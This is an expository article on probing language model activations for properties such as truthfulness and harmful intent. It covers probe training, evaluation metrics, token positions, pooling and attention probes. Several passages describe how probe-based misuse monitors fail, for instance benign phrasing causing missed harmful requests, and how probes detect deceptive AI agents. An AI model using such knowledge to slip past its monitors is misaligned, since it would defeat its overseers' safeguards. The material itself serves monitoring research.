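# Token-Level and Attention-Based Probing of Language Models

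## Tokens, activations and probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and estimates some property of the text the model is processing, such as whether a statement is true or whether a user wants help with a cyberattack. Training a probe usually leaves the model itself unchanged. Researchers use probes to find out what information a model holds at each stage of its computation. Developers use them as monitors that need little extra computation, since the model already produces the activations while it answers. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a simple probe on Llama-3.3-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, takes about 8,192 arithmetic operations per token. Running a second model of that size over the same text takes roughly 140 billion per token. Google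 has put probes against cyber misuse into user-facing versions of its Gemini models, drawing on work described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026).

The name "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which fitted a classifier to each layer of an image model and compared these classifiers to thermometers placed at many points. A year earlier, language researchers had trained similar classifiers on word vectors, as Belinkov (2021) recounts in *Probing Classifiers*. Researchers want scores for smaller pieces of text because a single score for a whole text doesn't identify the passage that produced it, and harmless text can mask a harmful passage. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probe's score could drop when a request for instructions on harassing people came after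 a request for a Barcelona itinerary.

### How a text becomes vectors

Before a language model processes a text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. The model looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, popularised a convenient picture of what happens there. Every token position has a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds to it:

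new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

The feed-forward block processes each position separately, while attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads. For a given position, each head computes weights over the positions it may draw on, then takes a weighted sum of transformed copies of the vectors at those positions. In the text-generating models covered here, attention is causal, so a head at position *i* can draw only on positions 1 to *i* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*).

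In "She sat on the bank of the river", the vector at "bank" would be the same if the sentence ended with "of England" instead, because a token's vector doesn't depend on later tokens. The vector at "river" can reflect the whole phrase.

A text of *n* tokens yields *n* vectors at every layer. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers, and each vector contains 8,192 numbers, so a text of 1,000 tokens produces 80,000 vectors, or about 655 million numbers. Most probes use a single layer near the middle of the model (McKenzie and colleagues used layer 31), which still leaves 1,000 vectors for this text to choose from or combine.

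Only the last vector can draw on everything before it, but it may not be enough on its own. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, point out that each activation contains earlier context only in compressed and filtered form, so combining positions may recover information that no single one retains. Later layers must compute everything about the text so far from the complete set of *n* vectors at a layer because, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains, the model's components communicate across layers and positions only through the residual stream.

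### A linear probe and how it is trained

The standard probe is linear:

p = sigmoid(w·x + b)

Here x is an activation, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a single number. The product w·x multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, which measures how far x lies along the direction w. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns the raw score z = w·x + b into a number between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, a score of 2 becomes 0.88 and a score of −2 becomes 0.12.

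To find w and b, the designer collects activations from labelled examples, with y = 1 where the property is present and y = 0 where it is absent, and runs logistic regression. This procedure minimises the average of a loss called cross-entropy:

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

A positive example that gets p = 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, while one that gets p = 0.1 has a loss of 2.3. In the simplest version of training, each example shifts w by a small multiple of (y − p)x, so confident mistakes change w the most. The problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

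Training a probe can still produce a useless direction. An activation has thousands of entries, and a training set may have only hundreds of examples, so some direction will often separate them perfectly by chance. Designers therefore penalise large weights and test the probe on examples held out of training. A good result on held-out examples still needs a baseline. When Alain and Bengio attached probes to an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, its random layers alone reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%.

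A simpler method needs no optimisation at all. Average the activations of the positive examples, average those of the negative examples, and subtract:

θ = μ₊ − μ₋

This is the difference-of-means direction. The probe scores a new activation by projecting it onto θ, and the threshold is halfway between the two projected means.

The two methods can give quite different directions. Suppose activations have two dimensions, and the difference of means between true and false statements is (2, 0). Topic, which is unrelated to truth, spreads both classes along the diagonal, so that within each class the variance is 5 along each axis and the covariance is 4. The direction that best separates the classes, called the Fisher discriminant, is the inverse of the covariance matrix times the difference of means, which is proportional to (5, −4). It tilts about 39 degrees away from the difference of means,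 so that most of the variation in topic cancels out. The class means are 1.5 standard deviations apart along the Fisher discriminant, compared with 0.9 along the difference of means. Logistic regression tends to make the same kind of correction.

Whether the correction is useful depends on the purpose. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, regard it as a weakness of logistic regression if the aim is to find the direction along which a model represents truth. In their experiments, difference-of-means probes classified about as accurately as logistic regression, and intervening on their directions changed the model's output more. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions between the two extremes in three models. They tested each direction for detection and for steering, which adds the direction to the activations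 to change the model's behaviour. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best directions for steering were closer to the difference of means than the best directions for detection in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

Probes that separate the same classes well can have very different directions. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studies models that receive conflicting instructions from the system prompt and the user. Logistic regression and the difference of means both separated the two outcomes cleanly, but the average cosine similarity between their directions was 0.069, where 1 means identical and 0 perpendicular. It is therefore a mistake to call a probe's w *the* direction for a concept. Belinkov notes more generally that a successful probe shows a correlation between activations and a property, but not whether the model uses that information.

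### Measuring a probe

A probe outputs a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a text is flagged. Suppose four harmful texts score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and five harmless ones score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. With the threshold at 0.5, the probe flags one of the five harmless texts, a false positive rate of 20%, and misses one of the four harmful ones, a false negative rate of 25%. The detection rate is the remaining 75%.

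AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. There are 20 such pairs here, and the harmful text scores higher in 18 of them, so the AUROC is 0.90. Guessing would give 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a score of 0.8 does not have to mean an 80% chance of harm.

A few high-scoring harmless texts can make a monitor useless while barely lowering its AUROC. Suppose the operator can tolerate no false alarms. The threshold must then rise above 0.7, and the probe catches two of the four harmful texts. If the harmless text at 0.7 had scored 0.95 instead, the AUROC would have fallen only to 0.80, but the probe could not have caught any harmful texts without a false alarm.

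This is why many evaluations report detection at a fixed false positive rate, often 1%. Even a 1% rate produces many false alarms when harm is rare. If 100 texts in a million are harmful, about 10,000 harmless ones are flagged. The best probe of McKenzie and colleagues had a mean AUROC above 0.91 on data unlike its training set, but caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false positive rate. The best language-model classifier they tried caught 55%. They consider a false positive rate of 20–40% workable if a flag only sends the text to a classifier that uses more compute.

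*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour by AI agents that use software tools, contains a more extreme case. A probe for false reports reached an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 7 of 37 deceptive runs at a 1% false positive rate, 21 at 2%, and all 37 at 5%. With so few deceptive runs, the exact detection rates are uncertain, but the increase is steep enough to take seriously.

The benchmark also counts false positives per turn but detections per run, and a run can last up to 60 turns. If errors on different turns were independent, a 1% false positive rate per turn would result in 18% of honest 20-turn runs being flagged.

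### Positions, combination and labels

The designer of a probe can decide three things separately: which positions the probe reads, how it combines them, and whether its label applies to a token, a span of neighbouring tokens or a whole text. Descriptions of probes often conflate these decisions. The four common designs differ as follows.

| Probe | Positions read | Combination | Usual output |
|---|---|---|---|
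| Last-token probe | The final one | None needed | One score per text |
| Mean-pooled probe | All permitted positions | Average with equal weights | One score per text |
| Token-level probe | Each permitted position, separately | None | One score per token |
| Attention probe | All permitted positions | Average with learned, token-dependent weights | One score per text |

"Permitted" positions are those in the detection mask, the set of positions that the designer allows the probe to read. The mask might cover only the user's message, or only the model's reply. The choice matters even for a last-token probe. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) by default reads the final token of the prompt after adding the chat template, the markup that separates speakers' turns. That token may well be markup instead of a word the user wrote. For one model, the paper also reports an average over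 all prompt tokens using the same probe direction, so the same direction can be applied at different positions.

A probe can score each token without reporting a separate result for each one. The *AgentDecept* probe scores every token that the agent wrote, then uses only the highest score as the result for the whole run. This last step makes it a sequence-level probe.

Attention probes cause the most confusion because they compute a weight for every token, and a heat map of those weights looks just like the output of a token-level probe. The probe uses the weights only to average the tokens' values into one score. If three tokens have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and values of 3, −1 and 0, the probe outputs a single raw score of 1.9. EleutherAI, a research group that published code for attention probes with several heads, likewise describes computing one weight per token and head, then summing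 the weighted values into one output for the sequence. Training normally compares only that final output with a label, so the weights of individual tokens are not checked separately.

### Three meanings of "attention-based"

The attention probe is one of three quite different methods called "attention-based". It computes its attention weights using a small set of its own parameters, which the designer trains on labelled texts. These weights need not resemble the ones the model's attention heads compute, and an attention probe could pool the activations of a model without attention.

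Another method trains a classifier on the model's attention maps. An attention map records how much each position draws on each earlier one in a given head, so the classifier receives information about where the model attends, but not directly about the information it retrieves from those positions. Belinkov includes attention weights among the internal quantities that a probing classifier can take as input.

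The remaining method probes the vectors that attention heads output, before the model adds them to the residual stream. Li, Patel and colleagues (*Inference-Time Intervention*, 2023) trained a separate linear probe for each head in each layer of LLaMA-7B, using 5,918 question-answer pairs labeled for truthfulness. Many probes did no better than chance (50%). The best reached 83.3% accuracy, which is probably slightly too high because the same validation data was used to select it from all the heads. Choi, Choi and colleagues (*The Truth Stays in the Family*, 2026) used head probes to measure whether answers stay faithful to a supplied text or image. They found that the accuracies of corresponding heads correlated at about 0.77 to 0.98 between a base model and the multimodal models derived from it.

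Both of these head-by-head studies used last-token probes, which read only the end of the answer and gave one score per answer for each head. The studies located the signal within the model's architecture but did not determine which words in the text carried it.

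## Where in a text the signal sits

Reading only the last token, as Li and colleagues and Choi and colleagues did, is still common. *LUMOS* (2026) feeds a model a question followed by an answer and predicts from the last token whether the answer is correct. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) predicts whether a sentence is grammatical from its last token, which is usually a punctuation mark. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reads the last token of the prompt partly because its vector "summarizes the whole prompt".

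### The case for the last token

The argument for probing the last position is that attention is causal, so only that position can draw on the whole text, and its vector must summarise the text. A probe that reads this vector should then find whatever the model has computed about the text.

Attention lets the last position draw on every earlier token, but doesn't ensure that it draws much on each one. A head's attention weights for one position add up to 1, so if a head at the last position puts 0.9 of its weight on one earlier token, all the other tokens share the remaining 0.1.

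The last token's vector need not summarize the text. Training rewards a language model for predicting the next token, and a vector can help with that without recording everything that came before. After "Boston is in the US." the model has to predict how the next sentence starts. The topic and style of the text help with that, but the truth of the sentence may help very little. The model also doesn't have to copy a fact into later vectors, because an attention head can fetch information from the position of "Boston" if a later word depends on it. The last vector is also the same size whether the text has ten tokens or ten thousand.

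Sometimes predicting the next token requires something like a summary. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* points out that the vector at the end of a question is one linear projection away from the scores for the first token of the answer. If the answer is a single word, the vector has to contain much of the information needed to choose it, but if the answer starts "The capital of Connecticut is", the model can choose the city several tokens later.

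Even a good summary might not help a linear probe. The probe applies the same weights to every text, so the information has to lie along roughly the same direction each time.

### One sentence, token by token

A more basic problem for a truth probe is that most positions in a sentence come before the sentence has made a claim that could be true or false. The table goes through "Boston is in the US.", treating each word and the full stop as one token.

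| Token | What the text has asserted so far | Truth value |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | Nothing, only a subject | None |
| is | Nothing | None |
| in | Nothing, since the place is missing | None |
| the | Nothing, since many places could follow | None |
| US | That Boston is in the US | True, if the sentence ends here |
| . | The same claim, now complete | True |

The sentence first has a truth value at "US", but this value is provisional until the full stop, because the sentence could have continued as "US Virgin Islands" and been false.

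The sentences "Boston is in the US" and "Boston is in the Netherlands" share their first four tokens, so the vectors at those positions are identical. Any probe must therefore give both sentences the same scores up to and including "the". At that point a probe might detect that the model assigns a high probability to "US" as the next token. This would reflect what the model has learned, but would not indicate which claim the text goes on to make.

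The vector at "US" is the first that can reflect the truth of the claim. The vector at the full stop can reflect it too, but only if the model moves the relevant information there or works it out again. The two positions are adjacent in this sentence, but in a long response hundreds of tokens may separate the claim from the end.

### The exact answer tokens

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, measured how much the choice of token position matters when probing free-form answers. They had four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer questions, labelled each answer correct or wrong, and trained logistic regression probes to predict the label from one token position at a time. They used the output of the feed-forward block as the probes' input because preliminary tests found no significant difference from the residual stream. The ten datasets included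 trivia, arithmetic, common-sense reasoning and film reviews.

They added the exact answer tokens to the usual candidates. These are the tokens that, if changed, would change whether the response is correct, ignoring anything the model generates afterwards. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the exact answer is "Hartford".

Applying this definition literally would mean editing every response and marking it again, so Orgad and colleagues used a shortcut. Where a question had a fixed set of possible answers, they used simple rules to find the answer in the response. For open questions, they searched for the known correct answer. If it wasn't there, they asked Mistral-7B-Instruct up to five times to copy out the short answer, and checked that the copied words occurred in the response. They dropped any question for which this failed, so that failed extractions could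 not indicate wrong answers. In a trial on 1,000 trivia questions, models successfully extracted the answers from their own responses 95–99% of the time.

For open questions, the procedure used string matching to find the correct answers and a language model to find the wrong ones, so the extracted words could start and stop in slightly different places for the two kinds of answer. A probe might rely on that difference rather than on whether the answer is correct.

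The truthfulness signal was strong immediately after the prompt, then weakened as the model wrote its response. It peaked at the exact answer and rose again towards the end, but not as high. Orgad and colleagues interpret the early signal as information about the model's general ability to answer the question. The table shows their AUROC figures for two models on trivia, arithmetic and Winobias, a test of which person a pronoun refers to.

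| Model and dataset | End of question | Last token of response | Last token of exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, trivia | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, pronouns | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, arithmetic | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trivia | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pronouns | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, arithmetic | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

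These figures suggest that the last vector does not summarise the text. The last position can draw on everything that earlier positions could, so if it held a summary, a probe there should do at least as well as a probe anywhere else. On trivia with Mistral, the last-position probe did worse than one at the end of the question, before the model had written any of its answer. Results can also differ sharply between neighbouring tokens. On the pronoun test with the base version of Mistral-7B, a probe scored 0.65 on the last token and 0.84 one token earlier.

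The exact answer is not always the best place to probe. With the same base model, a probe on the exact answer scored 0.84 on trivia, only 0.01 higher than one on the last token, and on questions about film roles it scored 0.01 lower. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, a probe at the end of the question scored highest, at 0.88 against 0.84 for the exact answer.

The signal can appear at the same position across datasets but lie along different directions. The rise and fall looked similar across nearly all the datasets, but a probe trained on one dataset and tested on another rarely beat a simple baseline that used only the model's output scores. Transfer worked mainly between tasks that require similar skills, such as two kinds of factual recall. So a probe still needs training examples from the task in question, even when the position is known.

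### Searching for the position

The exact-answer method needs a response that contains a short answer, and often a second model to find it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that a probe should not use a fixed position, because nobody knows in advance which token carries the signal. They use the Boston sentence to illustrate the last-token assumption, which would place the entire signal in the full stop. They divide a statement into a "pre-actualized" part, which cannot yet be true or false, and an "actualized" part that completes the claim. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", only "Latvia" is actualized. When they ran last-token probes over whole sentences, the probes produced confident predictions at tokens such as "the", "city" and "of".

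Their alternative, sAwMIL, treats each statement as a bag of token vectors with a single label. To learn what marks a true statement, it uses true statements as positive bags and uses false statements and statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate," as negative bags. A positive label means at least one token in the bag carries the signal, and a negative label means none does.

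Training starts with a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose boundary is chosen to leave the widest gap between two classes. This version is trained on bags of tokens to place the most informative tokens from the positive bags on one side of the boundary and all other tokens on the other.

The method then scores every token in the positive bags. A token keeps its positive label only if it is among the top-scoring fraction η and belongs to the actualized part of its statement. With η = 0.1 and 1,000 true statements of eight tokens each, at most 800 of the 8,000 tokens stay positive. The rest become negative examples, including every token of "The city of Riga is in". Finally, the method discards the grouping of tokens into statements and trains an ordinary support vector machine on the relabelled tokens.

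Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad repeat this process for false statements and for those that are neither true nor false, then convert the three scores into probabilities that add up to 1. They then use conformal prediction, which turns the scores into a set of plausible labels using labelled examples kept out of training. At a 90% setting, the set contains the right label at least 90% of the time, provided new statements resemble those examples. A set containing only "true" is a confident verdict, but the verdict is uncertain if the set also contains "neither". If the set is empty, the statement is too unusual to classify.

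sAwMIL was tested on 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. When the highest-scoring token anywhere in the sentence decided the verdict, probes trained on last tokens performed much worse, while sAwMIL performed as well as before.

This is good evidence that a last-token probe cannot simply be applied to every token in a sentence, which is expected because the probe never saw a mid-sentence token in training. It is weaker evidence that the last token lacks the signal. A three-class support vector machine trained on last tokens performed about as well as sAwMIL when it read the last token, although it transferred less well to other topics. The test statements also end with the decisive words, so the signal only has to carry over to the full stop. A fairer test of the last token would put the claim in the middle of a paragraph.

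The search is also only partly open-ended, because someone must mark the actualized part of each training statement for the relabelling step. Once trained, the probe works without those marks.

### Signals from the question and from the answer

A probe may read the right token but use the wrong information. "Columbia" is the correct answer to "What is the capital of South Carolina?" but the wrong answer to the same question about Georgia. To track correctness, a probe that reads "Columbia" must use information from the question that the model has carried to that token.

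In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested how often a probe's verdict depends on attention to the key tokens in the question, using 12 models and four question-answering datasets. The key tokens were the subject ("South Carolina") and the property asked about ("capital"). The researchers stopped all later positions from attending to these tokens in every layer up to the one the probe read. They classed an example as question-anchored if the probe's verdict changed, and as answer-anchored if it did not. Blocking randomly chosen question tokens made little difference.

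A second experiment, token patching, edits the question rather than the model's attention. Luo and colleagues took examples that the model had answered correctly and replaced the subject of each question with the subject of another random question, keeping the original answer. If "South Carolina" becomes "Georgia", the answer "Columbia" is wrong, and the prediction of a probe that tracks correctness should change. The flip rate is the share of examples in which the prediction changes. Across models and datasets, question-anchored examples had significantly higher flip rates than answer-anchored ones. Replacing random tokens caused far fewer flips in both groups, so the effect was not just due to garbled questions.

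Luo and colleagues also ran the model on the answer without the question. The probe's output changed substantially for question-anchored examples and stayed nearly the same for answer-anchored ones.

These tests agree partly because of how the examples were classified. An example counts as question-anchored if hiding the key question tokens changed the probe's verdict, so it isn't surprising that swapping or deleting those tokens changes it too. Examples near the probe's threshold will also flip more easily under any disturbance. A separate analysis gives better support for two distinct groups. It measured how strongly the probe's loss depended on attention to the key question tokens, and the results clustered around two values, one close to zero.

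It is less clear what the probe detects in answer-anchored cases. If its output stays the same when the question changes, it cannot be comparing the answer with the question. A long answer may contain enough information to be judged without the question, as in Luo and colleagues' example, where the response adds that Columbia houses the South Carolina State House. In other cases, the probe may rely on something that only correlates with correctness, such as signs that the model is guessing.

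Models answered question-anchored examples more accurately than answer-anchored ones. The question-anchored examples tended to concern well-known subjects, while the answer-anchored ones more often concerned obscure subjects. The probe is therefore most likely to ignore the question when the model is least reliable.

Using this distinction can improve a detector somewhat. Luo and colleagues trained one probe for each group and a third to estimate which group an example belongs to. For Llama-3-8B on PopQA, a dataset with many obscure subjects, combining the probes raised the AUROC from 0.887 to 0.921. Adjusting the attention from answer to question according to the estimated group raised it further, to 0.940.

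### Before and after the answer

Several studies find a useful signal at the end of the question, before the model has answered. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained probes at this position on trivia questions for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes predicted which answers would be correct, including on other knowledge datasets, and were more accurate than the confidence the models stated in words. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881 for predicting whether a program will pass its tests before the model has written any of it. Prompt length alone gave 0.657. The procedure also removes the linear effect of prompt length from the activations before training the probe, so the probe has to rely on more than prompt length.

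These probes estimate the model's chance of answering a question correctly, but they cannot identify which answers are correct. Orgad and colleagues note that a model sampled repeatedly may answer the same question correctly one time and incorrectly the next. If 18 of 30 sampled answers are correct, the probe gives the 12 wrong ones the same score as the rest, because the vector at the end of the question is the same for all 30.

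A probe on the exact answer can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. When Orgad and colleagues used such a probe to choose among 30 sampled answers, accuracy improved on every task they tried. The gain was 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions that Mistral-7B-Instruct usually got wrong or answered inconsistently.

Some of this information appears before the model states its answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that pass their activations through the same layers several times. Its probe read the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning. For the 412 responses that had not yet stated an answer, it predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758. Only 45 of these responses were incorrect, and across questions, surface features of the text predicted correctness about as well.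 But some signal remained when comparing two responses to the same question, which a reading taken at the end of the question could not provide.

Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, read three sizes of the Qwen3 model before the answer and at the answer's second-last token. Their method inserts a few trainable vectors into the input, usually at the beginning, and trains them together with a linear classifier while the model's own weights stay fixed. Later positions can attend to the inserted vectors, so training can change the information available at the position the classifier reads. Near the end of the answer, the method raised the 32-billion-parameter model's AUROC on trivia from 0.755 to 0.868.

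Even when used before the answer, it beat an ordinary linear probe used near the end in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. This comparison changes both the method and the position, so it doesn't show that activations are more informative before the model answers. The more interesting implication for the last-token argument is that the same model, with the same weights, can provide more usable information at a given position when the input prompts it to. An ordinary reading at that position evidently missed some of the information the model could supply.

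The improvement has drawbacks. Training five inserted vectors for the 8-billion-parameter model on trivia took about 85 minutes of GPU time, because every training step runs the language model. The method also transferred poorly. With Gemma 3 12B, training on two of the datasets and testing on the third gave AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.63.

### Averages over the whole answer

Some of the information in a response is spread across several tokens. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) found in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* that averaging over the generated tokens gave a better representation than any single token, though they used a very different measure.

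They gave Qwen3-14B the captions of 1,024 images, asked it to imagine each scene, and let it write 128 tokens. For every pair of captions *i* and *j* they computed the similarity of the language model's vectors, u, and of the vectors that DINOv2, a vision model, produced for the matching images, v:

K(i, j) = uᵢ·uⱼ  and  L(i, j) = vᵢ·vⱼ

The alignment score compares the similarities between captions in the language model with the similarities between images in the vision model. It is high when captions with similar vectors belong to images with similar vectors. The average over generated tokens scored 0.410, and the average over prompt tokens scored 0.184. Averaging over the prompt only matched the best single tokens near its end. Within the generated text, combining vectors from the first, middle and final thirds also worked better than using any one third. The same was true for mathematics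 and science problems, compared against model solutions, and for descriptions of proteins, compared against the proteins' physical structures.

The alignment score uses no labels and depends on all the similarities at once, whereas a probe needs only one direction that separates two labelled classes. Truth could occupy a single direction among thousands, which would be enough for a probe but barely affect the overall similarities. Conversely, a representation could distinguish beaches from kitchens well without revealing whether a statement about either is true.

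Averaging can also help or harm detection, depending on how many tokens carry the signal. Suppose a property shifts a token's vector by δ along the probe's direction, and every token has independent noise of size σ. If all 128 tokens carry the shift, their average keeps the full δ while the noise falls to σ/√128, so the signal-to-noise ratio is about 11 times higher than at a single token. If only one token carries it, the average shift is δ/128, and the ratio is about 11 times lower than at that token alone. Noise in real activations is not independent across tokens, so averaging removes less of it than this calculation suggests. Still, how widely the signal is spread may explain why the two sets of results disagree. The scene in a caption influences most of what the model writes about it, whereas the correctness of "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford" depends on one word.

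## Combining tokens by averages, maxima or learned attention

Every pooling rule involves an assumption about how many tokens carry the signal, but a probe's designer rarely knows this number. The mean suits a property that affects most of a text, such as its topic, while the maximum suits one that a single phrase reveals. An attention probe learns from labelled texts how much weight to give each token, but in several comparisons it did little or no better than the mean.

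### Fixed rules

Suppose a linear probe gives each token *j* in the detection mask a raw score s_j = v·x_j, where x_j is the token's activation and v is the probe's weight vector. Pooling combines the scores s_1 to s_n into one score f for the whole text. The table applies six pooling rules to a text whose six tokens score −2, −2, −2, −2, 4 and −2. Positive scores suggest harm.

| Rule | Score for the text | Result in the example |
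|---|---|---|
| Last token | f = s_n | −2 |
| Mean | f = (s_1 + … + s_n)/n | −1 |
| Maximum | f = the largest s_j | 4 |
| Maximum of rolling means | f = the largest average of T neighbouring scores | 1 with T = 2 |
| Exponential moving average | e_j = αs_j + (1 − α)e_{j−1}, and f = the largest e_j | 1.06 with α = 0.5 |
| Softmax | f = Σ a_j s_j, where a_j = exp(s_j/φ) / Σ_k exp(s_k/φ) | 3.93 with φ = 1, 0.39 with φ = 5 |

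The moving average starts at zero and goes through −1, −1.5, −1.75, −1.88, 1.06 and −0.47, so it peaks at the fifth token. The softmax rule gives the fifth token 99% of the weight when φ is 1 and 40% when φ is 5.

With a threshold of 0, the last-token and mean rules don't flag this text, but the other rules do. Whether it should be flagged depends on the fifth token. If that token is "launder" in a question about hiding money, the maximum is right to flag the text. But McKenzie and colleagues found that their probe flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", and stopped flagging it once they removed "emergency".

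Taking the maximum also makes false alarms more likely in longer texts, because each extra token is another chance for a high score. A threshold that works for short messages will therefore be too low for longer ones. With the mean, a single telling token counts for less as the text grows, so the probe is more likely to miss it.

The remaining rules are compromises between the mean and the maximum. A rolling mean is high only if several neighbouring tokens score high. McKenzie and colleagues used a window of 40 tokens, so one stray token adds only a fortieth of its score to the mean. The moving average has a similar effect but needs only one stored number, so it is convenient for scoring text as it is generated. The softmax rule approaches the mean as φ grows and the maximum as φ shrinks towards zero.

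"Max pooling" can also mean taking the largest value of each entry of the activation vector separately across tokens. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) do this in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, then train a classifier on the pooled vector. Unlike the maximum of the token scores, which always comes from one token, the pooled vector can combine entry 1 from the third token with entry 2 from the ninth, so it may not resemble the activation of any token in the text.

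The pooling rule also affects what the probe learns. With the mean, every token contributes equally to each update to v, whereas with the maximum, only the highest-scoring token contributes. A direction trained under one rule may therefore work badly under another. Sadeghi and Becker scored texts by their maximum along directions computed from averaged activations, and this never beat using the last token.

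### The attention probe

An attention probe has two lists of weights instead of one. The query, q, determines how much each token counts, and v determines what it counts for:

a_j = exp(q·x_j) / Σ_k exp(q·x_k)

f = Σ_j a_j (v·x_j)

The weights a_j are positive and add up to 1. For Llama-3.3-70B, the probe has 16,384 learned weights, twice as many as a linear probe, and needs about twice as much computation per token.

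According to EleutherAI, the earliest known attention probe appeared in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, where it played a minor part. The paper tested whether probes improve when they read the output of a sparse autoencoder, which represents an activation using a few features from a large learned set. Attention probes strengthened the ordinary baselines, so the autoencoder-based probes outperformed them less often.

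In the six-token example, suppose q·x_j is 3 for the fifth token and 0 for the others. Since exp(3) is about 20.1, the fifth token's weight is 20.1/25.1, or 0.80, and the others get 0.04 each. The text's score is 0.80 × 4 − 0.20 × 2, or about 2.8.

The score changes greatly if the query puts most weight on the wrong token. If the value of 3 belongs to the first token instead, the text scores −1.8, although the alarming token is still there. McKenzie and colleagues found this problem in a request involving a signal jammer. v gave its highest score to "jammer", but the query put most weight on "research" and "purposes", and the probe classified the request as low-stakes.

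That mistake could not have happened with the maximum or softmax rule, because both give the most weight to the highest-scoring tokens. An attention probe can give most of its weight to a low-scoring token. This is useful when a phrase such as "in the video game" really makes a request harmless, but it also means that innocent-sounding words can cause the probe to miss a harmful request.

Several of the fixed rules are special cases of the attention probe:

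- If q is zero, every token gets the weight 1/n and the result is the mean.
- If q = v/φ, the result is the softmax rule. Making q a larger and larger multiple of v brings the result closer to the maximum. In the example, q = v already gives 3.93, and q = 3v gives almost exactly 4.
- If the probe adds a position bias, m·j, to each q·x_j, a large positive m gives the last token. With m = 3 and an otherwise zero query, the last token gets 95% of the weight. A negative m favours the start of the text.

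Shuffling the activation vectors would not change the score of a probe that has no position bias. Word order can affect such a probe's score only to the extent that the model has already encoded it in the activations. Rolling means and moving averages, by contrast, depend on the order of the vectors.

Shabalin and Belrose of EleutherAI gave the probe several heads, each with its own query, values and position bias, and added up their results:

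f = Σ_h Σ_j a_{h,j} (v_h·x_j)

A single head that puts more weight on one informative passage must put less on another. Adding a second head lets one focus on a few tokens while the other weights all tokens almost equally. In the example, a focused head and a uniform head with the same v would contribute 2.8 and −1, which sum to 1.8. Kramár and colleagues also pass each activation through a small neural network before computing queries and values.

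All these probes depend on a weighted average of token vectors. Sarfati and colleagues describe an alternative, covariance pooling, which records how pairs of activation entries vary together across the text. This can distinguish two texts with the same average activation, for instance if two entries rise and fall together in one text but move in opposite directions in the other. The drawback is size, since an activation with 8,192 entries has over 33 million distinct pairs.

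### How the query learns

Training adjusts q and v together. Let z_k = q·x_k. Because the attention weights must add up to 1, raising z_k increases the weight of token *k* and reduces all the others. Working through the softmax formula, the effect on the text's score is

∂f/∂z_k = a_k s_k − a_k Σ_j a_j s_j = a_k (s_k − f)

A change in q changes z_k in proportion to x_k, so

∂f/∂q = Σ_j a_j (s_j − f) x_j

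As with a linear probe, each labelled text shifts the query q by a small multiple of (y − p) times this gradient. For a positive example, the update moves q towards the activations of tokens that score above the text's current score and away from the activations of tokens that score below it.

If q starts at zero in the six-token example, f is −1. The fifth activation has a coefficient of (4 + 1)/6 = 0.83 in the sum, and each of the others has a coefficient of −0.17. If the text is a positive example, the query moves towards the fifth activation and away from the others.

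This only works if v already scores that token differently. If all tokens have the same score, every s_j equals f and the query doesn't move. The gradient for v is Σ a_j x_j, which is the mean activation while q is zero. An attention probe that starts with q at zero therefore first learns roughly what a mean-pooled probe would learn, and only then moves away from the mean. If only one token in a 200-token text is informative, it initially contributes 1/200 of the update to v, and its coefficient in the update to q is equally small.

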